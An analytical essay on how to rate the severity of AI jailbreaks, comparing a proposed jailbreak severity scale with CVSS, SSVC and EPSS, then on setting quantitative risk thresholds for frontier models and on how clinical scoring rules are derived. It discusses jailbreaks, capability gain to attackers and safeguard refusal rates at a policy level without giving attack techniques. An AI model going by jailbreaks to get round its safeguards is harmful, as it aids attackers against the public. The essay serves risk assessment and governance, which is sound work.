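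The scale leaves the deployment decision largely open. In June, Anthropic said it would use the ratings to calibrate its response. For the most severe class, it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example of that class was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The company did not name a level at which it would withdraw a model. CNAS includes withdrawal in its proposal for government, which matches stronger responses to higher risk. Its options for the model range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with wider safeguard repairs and user identity checks in between.

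### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can change even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 that affected widely used logging software.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools and models can do at the time. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been high, because the jailbreak would have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. Scoring then stops, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

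When deciding how to respond to a jailbreak, it is sensible to consider whether attackers could get the same result without the model. Taking the model offline achieves little if they could get that result from a free scanner. Clinical rules have no real equivalent of this consideration, because a fracture is equally serious whether or not other patients have one.

Because the baseline moves, raters need to date each rating and revisit it. The score for capability gain will tend to fall as other tools improve, while the score for discoverability can jump to its maximum on the day someone publishes the technique. A jailbreak that rated low in March because a trusted researcher had kept it secret could rate much higher in April, after publication.

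The second concerns risk across the industry. If several developers release models with similar abilities, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds little to what the others already provide. The rating would fall even though attackers had more models to exploit. OpenAI's option to relax its safeguards after a competitor's release raises a similar problem. A low CJS rating means that a jailbreak adds little danger, so it doesn't establish that the model is safe to leave on the market.

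### Whether the points should add up

Adding points assumes that a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes gets the same initial level as one that scores 1 on all four, because both total 4. The first gives experts serious help with a single vulnerability, but it takes great skill to use and its finder has kept it confidential. The second gives attackers slightly more help than existing tools do, on a modest range of tasks. The two may be equally serious, but their equal totals alone don't show that they are.

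There is a reasonable argument for adding points. The harm from a jailbreak is plausibly the product of the damage an attack can do, the number of targets, the chance that an attacker gets it to work and the number of attackers who have it. Multiplying quantities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If each point on every axis tripled the harm, for example, three extra points would mean 27 times the harm, whichever axes they came from. This fits Anthropic's description of the levels as "logarithmic in spirit". But adding works only if a point multiplies harm by about the same amount on each axis, and the draft offers no data on whether it does.

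Capability gain needs its own stopping rule for the same reason. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does no extra harm, however public and easy to use it is. A plain sum would still give it points for those traits. On the other axes, zero means "little" rather than "none", because a jailbreak that works on one vulnerability can still do damage through it, and a confidential technique can leak.

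Under the stopping rule, the difference between 0 and 1 for capability gain matters a great deal. A jailbreak that is public, broad and easy to use rates CJS-0 if raters give it 0 for capability gain, but if they give it 1, its points on the other three axes count too. Raters could easily disagree over that point, since they have to decide which existing tools are comparable and whether the model's output is better.

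The Fable 5 dispute was mostly about this axis. The Amazon technique would score at or near 0 on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models could do the same work, but near the top on the officials' account. The scale would have directed both sides to a testable question, whether other available models could produce the same results, though it would not have resolved the disagreement by itself. Anthropic ran those comparisons during the roughly two weeks of review that followed the order. The government had acted three days after the release, so a scale would help in the next case only if someone could run the tests much faster or both sides agreed on what to do in the meantime.

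The upward-only rule corrects only one of the two errors that can come from adding up points. Raters can raise the level of a narrow jailbreak that exposes a catastrophic flaw, which is almost exactly the case described in Anthropic's first reason for raising a level. But they can't lower the level of a trivial jailbreak that collects many points for being public and easy. Like a clinical rule with a low cut-off, the scale will miss fewer serious cases and raise more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it only moves a bug up the repair queue, but far more if it contributes to the suspension of a widely used model, as the 19 days without Fable 5 showed.

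### Who chose the weights

Anthropic's draft adds the four scores without weighting them, so an axis with more points available has more influence on the total. Anthropic says it is building the scale from its own experience of preventing misuse, with feedback from industry partners and the government. It did not fit the points to a record of which jailbreaks had led to harm. The scale may still be accurate, since equal weights sometimes predict about as well as fitted ones, but how much each axis counts is still a judgment by the people who drew up the scale.

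Other people have made different choices. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs a bug bounty programme for AI, uses this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of developers affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects affected + 0.30 × danger of the outputs)

Each input runs from 0 to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 10. The numbers of developers and models that a jailbreak affects together account for 40% of the weight, although neither is an axis on Anthropic's scale. Using a plain sum is also a problem, because a technique that worked on every model and every subject would score 7 out of 10 even with a danger score of zero.

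CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's announcement. Three are close to Anthropic's: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, over a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes, so its proposal is structured judgment. It would also have two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity.

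Who does the rating matters because many of the inputs need interpretation. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter's analysis of the draft, warns that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, as software vendors do when they score their own flaws. It recommends moving the work to a body with wider membership, preferably the AI Vulnerability Scoring System project at OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project, whose other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

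By November the Frontier Model Forum had its own version. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes. The Forum's sponsorship could help prevent every developer and regulator from using a different scale, which Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome. It does less for the scale's credibility, because the Forum represents the developers.

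Agreement between raters would be fairly easy to check. Several companies and a government tester could each score the same jailbreak reports without seeing one another's results. If their scores often differed by a level or more, a CJS rating would be a poor basis for an argument between a developer and a regulator, no matter who owned the scale.

### What happened with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* sorts inputs into four groups. Base inputs describe the flaw itself and stay constant, threat inputs change over time, environmental inputs depend on where an organisation uses the software, and supplemental inputs add further information. The CJS scale has no such division and adds together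 properties of the technique and facts about the outside world that may soon change.

If an organisation fills in only the base inputs in CVSS, the rest default to worst-case values. Resilient Cyber reports that most organisations never fill in the rest. Even so, the US government and many companies relied mainly on base scores for years to set repair deadlines.

CVSS base scores were a poor guide to which flaws attackers would use. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the Association for Computing Machinery, which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The comparison is a little unfair, because CVSS is meant to communicate how severe a flaw is, and a severe flaw may never attract an attacker. The mistake was using a severity score to predict attacks. The CJS scale could be misused in the same way, perhaps more easily, because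 its ratings for ease of weaponisation and discoverability look like predictions of how soon an attack will come. Treating them that way would be premature until someone has compared the ratings with later misuse.

Security specialists developed two alternatives. One is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree. An analyst answers a short series of questions, and each combination of answers leads to a recommended priority without any points being added up. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with SSVC. The change added facts that a CVSS base score leaves out, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet.

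A tree can handle an input that overrides all the others, which a sum cannot do without a special rule. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, part of the documentation for SSVC, sets out one component of CVSS in this form. The component covers a flaw's effects on other systems:

- High, if those effects could endanger people's safety
- Medium, if they could not, but the flaw could seriously compromise the other systems' confidentiality, integrity or availability
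- Low, in all other cases

A danger to safety sets the level, and reassuring answers to other questions can't lower it. Anthropic's rule of stopping at zero capability gain works the same way in the opposite direction. A full tree for jailbreaks could begin with capability gain and then ask about breadth, existing misuse and what the model has access to. Resilient Cyber notes that a jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, a difference that Anthropic's four axes don't capture. Someone still has to choose a tree's questions and branches, and SSVC depends on data about each flaw that are still incomplete.

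The other alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its designers fitted a statistical model with more than 1,400 inputs to data on real attacks, so the data determined the weights. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs. EPSS does not account for the importance of the affected system or the damage an attack would do, so an organisation still has to combine the EPSS probability with a judgment of severity.

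A jailbreak version of EPSS would estimate the chance that someone uses a given technique in a real attack within a set period. Fitting one would require records of many jailbreaks, including those never used in an attack. Developers are best placed to collect these records because they monitor their own models for misuse, but they would have to pool them and use the same definitions. A common severity scale could help with that, even if its totals predicted little, as long as raters recorded the date and each of the four axis scores.

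## Scoring by the estimated probability of harm, and setting the limit

EPSS estimates how likely an attack is, but not how much damage it would do. A risk threshold covers both, because it limits the probability of harm of a stated size. Regulators in other industries have set such limits for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to once in 114,155 years of flying. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

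Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit for AI under which a model must not raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% limit on the chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. To apply a limit like this, people have to estimate the model's risk and decide where to set the limit. A lack of data weakens the estimate, but more data would not settle where to set the limit, because that is a judgment about how much harm people should have to accept.

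### The case for and against

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they address the harm itself. How much harm a model might lead to depends not only on its abilities but also on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get access to the model, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers who ignore likelihood may set capability thresholds that are too strict.

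Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers. If it states its cyber and biological limits in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can check whether it is tolerating far more risk in one area than in the other. Capability thresholds don't allow this check, because nobody can say whether "meaningful" help with a pathogen is as dangerous as an automated attack on a hardened network. However, as Koessler and colleagues concede, a company could make the same comparison using risk estimates alone, without setting a limit.

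If a regulator sets only a limit, companies can also look for cheaper or better safeguards, because the law does not require today's methods. But the regulator then has to check every company's estimate and may need to make its own.

The strongest argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

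Another objection is that a general-purpose model resembles electricity, whose suppliers cannot foresee every use and are not responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem, since causing a harm is not always enough to make someone liable for it. A regulator could likewise specify which effects count, for example by including single events that cause large-scale harm and excluding job losses caused by AI.

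Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, so regulators could require them to use a different assessor for each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the overall estimate.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds now, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. The company would first choose its risk threshold, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally identify the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits indirectly, to decide which safety measures to require. Under this arrangement, an AI company makes its most uncertain estimates when it has no finished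 model waiting for release. However, a bad estimate can become part of a capability threshold and never be rechecked.

### From a limit to test results

Campos and colleagues describe how a company could connect its limit to things it can measure. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign that safeguards work, such as the share of misuse attempts they stop. The company pairs the two so that it may proceed with a model that reaches a certain risk score only if the safeguards reach the matching control score.

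Suppose the limit is a 1% chance per year of some defined harm, and that a model with a certain hacking score would create a 5% chance if it had no safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least 80% of the risk. If a stronger model would create a 20% chance, they must remove at least 95%. Once a company has set its limit and measured the model, it can calculate how strong the safeguards must be. If the company cannot make them that strong, Campos and colleagues say development must stop until it can.

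OpenAI's release of Astra lacked this link, since the company published no minimum refusal rate. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, but this does not reduce the risk by 91.5%, because an attacker can try again and the requests that get through may be the most harmful ones. Setting a minimum would therefore require a risk model that translates the refusal rate into a change in the probability of harm.

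### Building an estimate

Engineers estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it down into smaller events they know more about. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, traces the method to a study of reactor safety that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Once every branch has a probability, analysts can calculate the probability of the disaster.

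SaferAI has adapted this approach to cyberattacks that use AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack. For each, they estimated the expected economic damage per year from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and gave each step its own probability.

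The next table uses invented figures to show the same kind of calculation for a simple ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of entering the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then reaching important systems | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 50% | 50% |
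| Chance of then locking the data | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that the whole attempt succeeds | 2% | 4.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 81 |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $405 million |

No input rises by more than half, but the expected damage quadruples. Someone who tested the model's help with each step separately might see only modest gains. Murray and colleagues similarly criticize current safety frameworks for treating capabilities in isolation and so ignoring how they combine.

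Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability takes into account that the earlier steps succeeded. In a two-step attack, for example, half the attackers might be skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But 41% of the attacks would succeed, because most of the attackers who get past the first step are skilled.

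A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it influences, and a table for each variable that gives the probability of its values for every combination of its causes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose these networks as a basis for cyber limits in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They found that many of the thresholds in companies' frameworks rested only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about real attacks. Magic's threshold was unusually specific. One of its conditions was that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new security flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, to a tenth or less.

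Their worked example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money. They split AI's effect into parts such as more realistic messages, better personal targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and they also consider how AI helps defenders. When a new test or incident is relevant to one part, analysts can update that part and recalculate the whole. The drawback is that the network requires many probabilities. A variable with five yes-or-no causes has 32 combinations of causes, and someone has to supply a probability for each unless the analysts simplify the table.

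### Questioning experts

For attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues took their figures from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They could not estimate from historical data how much a new model would add, so they asked nine cybersecurity experts in a modified Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss their differences and then estimate again. For one of the nine scenarios, the experts gave a central estimate and a range for each factor, assuming that a model could do benchmark tasks of a stated difficulty.

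The experts differed widely in how confident they were in their own estimates. They disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and less about probabilities, which must fall between 0 and 1. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones a deployment decision is about.

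The researchers combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the combined estimate is. Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If all four errors went the same way, the combined estimate would be off by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so a more typical range is a factor of 9 in either direction, which still makes the top of the range 81 times the bottom.

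The AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which are now dated. The method infers risk from two benchmarks, so it cannot distinguish between AI systems that can do every task on both.

Because few people are experts in both AI and a given danger, SaferAI has also tried using language models as estimators, as described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The models' estimates of probabilities were close to those of the human experts. Their estimates of quantities often showed a much smaller effect from AI, and their ranges were narrower, especially at high levels of AI ability. A developer that replaced its experts with language models might get lower estimates with narrower ranges, and nobody knows whether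 these would be more accurate.

Another way to improve a panel is to weight its members by performance, as the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed. The experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving a range for each. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow enough to be useful and contain the true answer about as often as they claimed. An expert whose ranges usually miss may get none. Suitable test questions are hard to find for frontier AI. The organisers could ask about last year's ransomware losses, which are known, but someone who estimates them well may have no particular insight into what an unreleased model will do.

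### Deriving the limit from costs

Medicine has a simple method for deciding how much uncertainty to accept before acting. In 1975 the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a patient who may or may not have a disease, and a treatment that helps the sick but harms the healthy. They showed that the probability at which a doctor should start treatment depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

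The same reasoning applies to releasing a model that may be dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is. Let B be the benefit lost by withholding a safe model, and H the net harm of releasing a dangerous one. Withholding the model counts as zero. Releasing it brings B with probability 1 − p and costs H with probability p, so its expected value is

(1 − p) × B − p × H

This is positive only when

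p < B / (B + H)

If H is 999 times B, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The developer should release the model if the probability of danger is lower than that, and withhold it otherwise.

The ratio of H to B is itself a guess, and the table shows what happens if 999 is too high or too low by a factor of up to 100.

| Harm of releasing a dangerous model | Highest acceptable probability of danger |
|---|---|
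| 9.99 × B | 1 in 11 |
| 99.9 × B | 1 in 101 |
| 999 × B | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9,990 × B | 1 in 9,991 |
| 99,900 × B | 1 in 99,901 |

When the harm is much larger than the benefit, the limit is almost exactly B divided by H, so an error in H changes the limit by about the same factor. A decision based on expected value should use the average harm, which depends mostly on the largest possible values, so choosing the middle row as a compromise would be a mistake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that H is 999 times B, a 10% chance that it is 100 times smaller than that and a 10% chance that it is 100 times larger. The average is about 10,800 times B, which makes the limit roughly eleven times stricter than the one in the middle row.

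The estimate of p is uncertain too. If experts put p at 1 in 3,000 and could be wrong by a factor of 9 either way, the true figure might be anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 330. A limit of 1 in 1,000 falls inside that range, which is a reason to follow the advice of Koessler and colleagues and let the comparison between estimate and limit inform the decision without determining it. The comparison is more useful when the two are far apart. A model with an estimated p of 1 in 20 would exceed the same limit even if the estimate were nine times too high.

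The formula also assumes that the developer must either release the model now or withhold it for good. Often the developer could instead delay the release to add safeguards, and then B is only the benefit lost during the delay. If the delay would remove the danger and lose a tenth of the benefit that permanent withholding would lose, the limit for releasing immediately falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. A developer could therefore reasonably delay a model that it would release today if better safeguards were never going to exist.

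Few regulators have derived their limits from costs and benefits in this way. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied them from other industries or countries. Copying has produced some agreement on the risk to one person, which many regulators cap at 1 in a million per year. But limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, so a company could defend almost any limit by choosing which precedent to cite.

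Maritime regulators calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, measuring benefit by airlines' revenue, and applied the ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model helped make it.

### False precision, baselines and consent

A figure such as 1 in 3,000 can look more scientific than it is. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want and make it look plausible. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a developer should still publish a number, even if it is a guess, and then update it. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, and they expect honest numbers to discredit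 the companies. Their argument does not depend on that expectation, because a company that releases a model has already treated the remaining risk as acceptable, and a published figure lets outsiders challenge that judgment. None of the five frameworks they reviewed, all from 2025 or earlier, stated how much risk could remain after safeguards.

Murray and colleagues add that estimating a number for each step lets experts see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may not know that they differ only about the number of attackers. These are good reasons to publish estimates with their ranges and assumptions, but they do not justify stopping or approving a release because an estimate falls slightly above or below a limit.

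An estimate also covers only the routes to harm that someone thought of. Collman and colleagues want companies to include a figure for unknown dangers, because any list of foreseeable ones is bound to be incomplete. That figure would be the least reliable part of the total, since nobody can draw an event tree for an event they haven't imagined, but leaving it out amounts to setting the risk from unknown dangers at zero.

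Many of these harms already happen without AI, so a limit usually has to apply to the risk a model adds. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The choice of baseline is less clear. It could be a world with no AI, or the present world with every model already on the market. The second option has the same weakness here as in jailbreak ratings, since every company can point to its competitors' models to excuse its own.

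The choice of baseline affects the result even for a single company. Suppose it releases ten models in turn, and each adds a 1 in 1,100 chance of disaster compared with the one before. Every release passes a limit of 1 in 1,000, but together they add nearly 1 in 100. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Murray and colleagues start from attacks with little or no use of AI. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to estimate the longer AI is in use, and it may lead a company to withhold a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. A regulator could address both concerns by limiting the risk added by each release as well as the total added since a fixed date.

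The most difficult objection is that the people a model puts at risk cannot refuse that risk, whereas a patient can usually refuse a treatment. The developer also receives much of the benefit and would bear little of the harm. In the example above, a company that counted only 1% of the harm would set its limit at 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 1,000, even if its arithmetic were correct.

The definition of risk can obscure the difference between harm to a company and harm to the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The safety guide ISO/IEC 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO 31000, a company could count both a missed launch and an attack on the public as risks.

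Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators should set the limit. Campos and colleagues say the same and specify a democratically legitimate process. Until regulators set a limit, Campos and colleagues want each developer to state its own, after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The people at risk could then see what the company had decided on their behalf, though they would still have no say in the decision. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps.

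### A survey of 166 experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part. Answers ranged from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The table gives the average answer for some of the statements.

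| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
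| Companies should set thresholds alone for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

On average, the experts wanted neither companies nor governments to decide alone, though they rejected company control much more firmly. They were less sure whether thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as numerical ranges. On that statement, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest neutral share for any statement. One participant in a parallel public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

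People from the private sector agreed less with some of these ideas. They averaged −0.08 on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, the central recommendation of Koessler and colleagues, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. They also agreed less that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 compared with 1.33).

The survey is better evidence about how to design thresholds than about whether to have them. Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. The sample was not random, and only 116 people completed the survey. It also took place almost two years before OpenAI placed a model at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so opinions may have changed.

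### European tiers and an American hazard scale

The European Union's AI Act requires measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose models to reflect how severe and probable those risks are. Its Code of Practice, which gives more detail for providers of the most advanced models, covers four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the Code must follow a structured process to identify their models' risks, considering the models' capabilities among other sources of risk.

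Signatories must also model those risks and estimate their size. Jackson and colleagues report in their workshop paper that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have no consensus on which methods qualify. One company could build a Bayesian network with ranges for every step, another could write a few paragraphs about plausible attacks, and both could claim to comply.

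A risk tier may commit a company to little. METR's sample safety framework (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, describes an unacceptable tier as a level at which the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. This definition is circular until a company adds a number or a concrete description. METR offers the framework as a template for complying with regulation and says it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

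In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline from November that names no author or sponsor, would no longer let companies choose the levels. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a common hazard scale for AI within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have required safeguards. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its risk. The outline contains no statutory text.

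This scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A laboratory can look up the containment level required for a pathogen without having to calculate the probability of an outbreak. An AI hazard scale would work more like a set of capability thresholds than a risk threshold, and the government would define the levels. This would address the conflict of interest that worried the surveyed experts and subject every developer to the same requirements.

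The agencies would still need to decide where one level ends and the next begins. Under the outline, they would test the levels against real incidents, which would help with kinds of harm that have already occurred. For other kinds, they would have to rely on scenarios, expert estimates, and a view of how much risk the public should bear, for which the outline gives no figure.

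## Deriving a score from cases or from experts

Building a score requires choosing its inputs and deciding how much each one counts. The doctors who developed the Ottawa ankle rule could use data for both, because X-rays showed which patients had a fracture. AI developers have almost no record of which models led to severe harm, so they need a substitute for that record or a method that doesn't require outcome data.

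### How the Ottawa rule was derived

Stiell and colleagues (1992), in *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography*, collected data over five months in the emergency departments of two university hospitals. The pilot included 155 adults with recent ankle injuries, and the main study included 750. Emergency doctors recorded 32 findings for each patient before the X-ray. A doctor who had already seen a fracture on the film might have pressed harder on the bone or recorded doubtful tenderness as definite.

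The researchers checked how reliably doctors recorded each finding, using a statistic called kappa. Two doctors will sometimes agree by luck, and kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two doctors examine the same 100 patients, each finds tenderness in 40, and they agree on 80. Chance alone would make them agree on 52% of patients (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare findings. If two reviewers each flag five of 100 AI models as dangerous, and never the same five, they still agree on the other 90, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

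Stiell and colleagues then tested whether each finding was associated with fractures and combined the findings in two ways. Logistic regression gives each finding a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability. Recursive partitioning splits the patients by one finding, splits the resulting groups by another, and continues until some groups contain few or no fractures.

Doctors took 689 sets of ankle X-rays, which showed 70 significant fractures. All 70 were in people who had pain near the malleoli and at least one of three other features: bone tenderness, inability to bear weight, or an age of at least 55. Doctors still check for the first two today. A rule of X-raying only people who met these criteria therefore had a sensitivity of 100%. Its specificity was 40.1%, so it cleared about 248 of the 619 cases without a fracture and would have reduced ankle X-rays by 36%.

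The researchers prioritized sensitivity because they wanted doctors to feel confident about ordering fewer X-rays. Most patients were already getting one, so a false alarm added no burden, whereas a missed fracture was a new harm.

Catching 70 out of 70 fractures does not prove that a rule catches every fracture. A rule that missed 4% of fractures would still catch all 70 in about 6% of such studies, and a perfect result was more likely here because the researchers had chosen the rule to fit these patients. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) tested and refined the rules on 1,032 new patients, then tested the refined version on another 453. The current rule has no age criterion.

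### Why a score needs many events

Statisticians call a case in which the outcome happens an event, such as a fracture in the Ottawa study. Suppose that study had found only five fractures, and that each of the 32 findings was unrelated to fractures but occurred in half of all patients. Each finding would have a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all five patients with fractures, so on average one of the 32 would seem to catch every fracture. With 70 fractures, such a coincidence is practically impossible.

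A shortage of events also distorts the weights of inputs that do matter. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, simulated thousands of data sets and found that logistic regression tended to exaggerate the weights when there were few events. If an input separates every event from every non-event, logistic regression cannot produce a finite weight for it. A correction by the statistician David Firth solves that problem and removes most of the exaggeration.

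The traditional rule of thumb is at least ten events per candidate input. A score with five candidates needs about 50 events, which means 500 cases if the outcome occurs in 10% of them. Inputs that the researchers tried and rejected also count as candidates. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of children with appendicitis, had 27 events and a model with three inputs, or nine events per input. But the researchers had picked the third input from four ultrasound signs after seeing which ones fitted the data, so they had tried six inputs in total and had only 4.5 events for each.

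The Ottawa study had only about two fractures per candidate finding, yet its decision rule did well in many later studies. The findings in the final rule may have been strong signs of a fracture, and the researchers had the chance to correct the rule on new patients. Van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the evidence for requiring ten events per input was weak. Of three earlier simulation studies, one supported the requirement, one found severe problems mainly at two to four events per input, and one found that substantial problems could persist above ten.

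Riley, Ensor and colleagues, in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, replaced the rule of thumb in 2020 with a calculation for each score. Researchers state how many candidate inputs they have, how common the outcome is and how well they expect the inputs to predict it. They then work out how many cases they need to meet each of four targets, and use the largest answer:

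1. Estimate the overall rate of the outcome to within five percentage points.
2. Keep the average error in the predicted probabilities small.
3. Limit overfitting, so that predictions need to move no more than 10% back towards the average.
4. Keep the score's apparent fit to its own data close to its fit in new patients.

The third target is usually the most demanding. For k candidate inputs, the number of cases it requires is

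n = k / (−0.1 × ln(1 − R² / 0.9))

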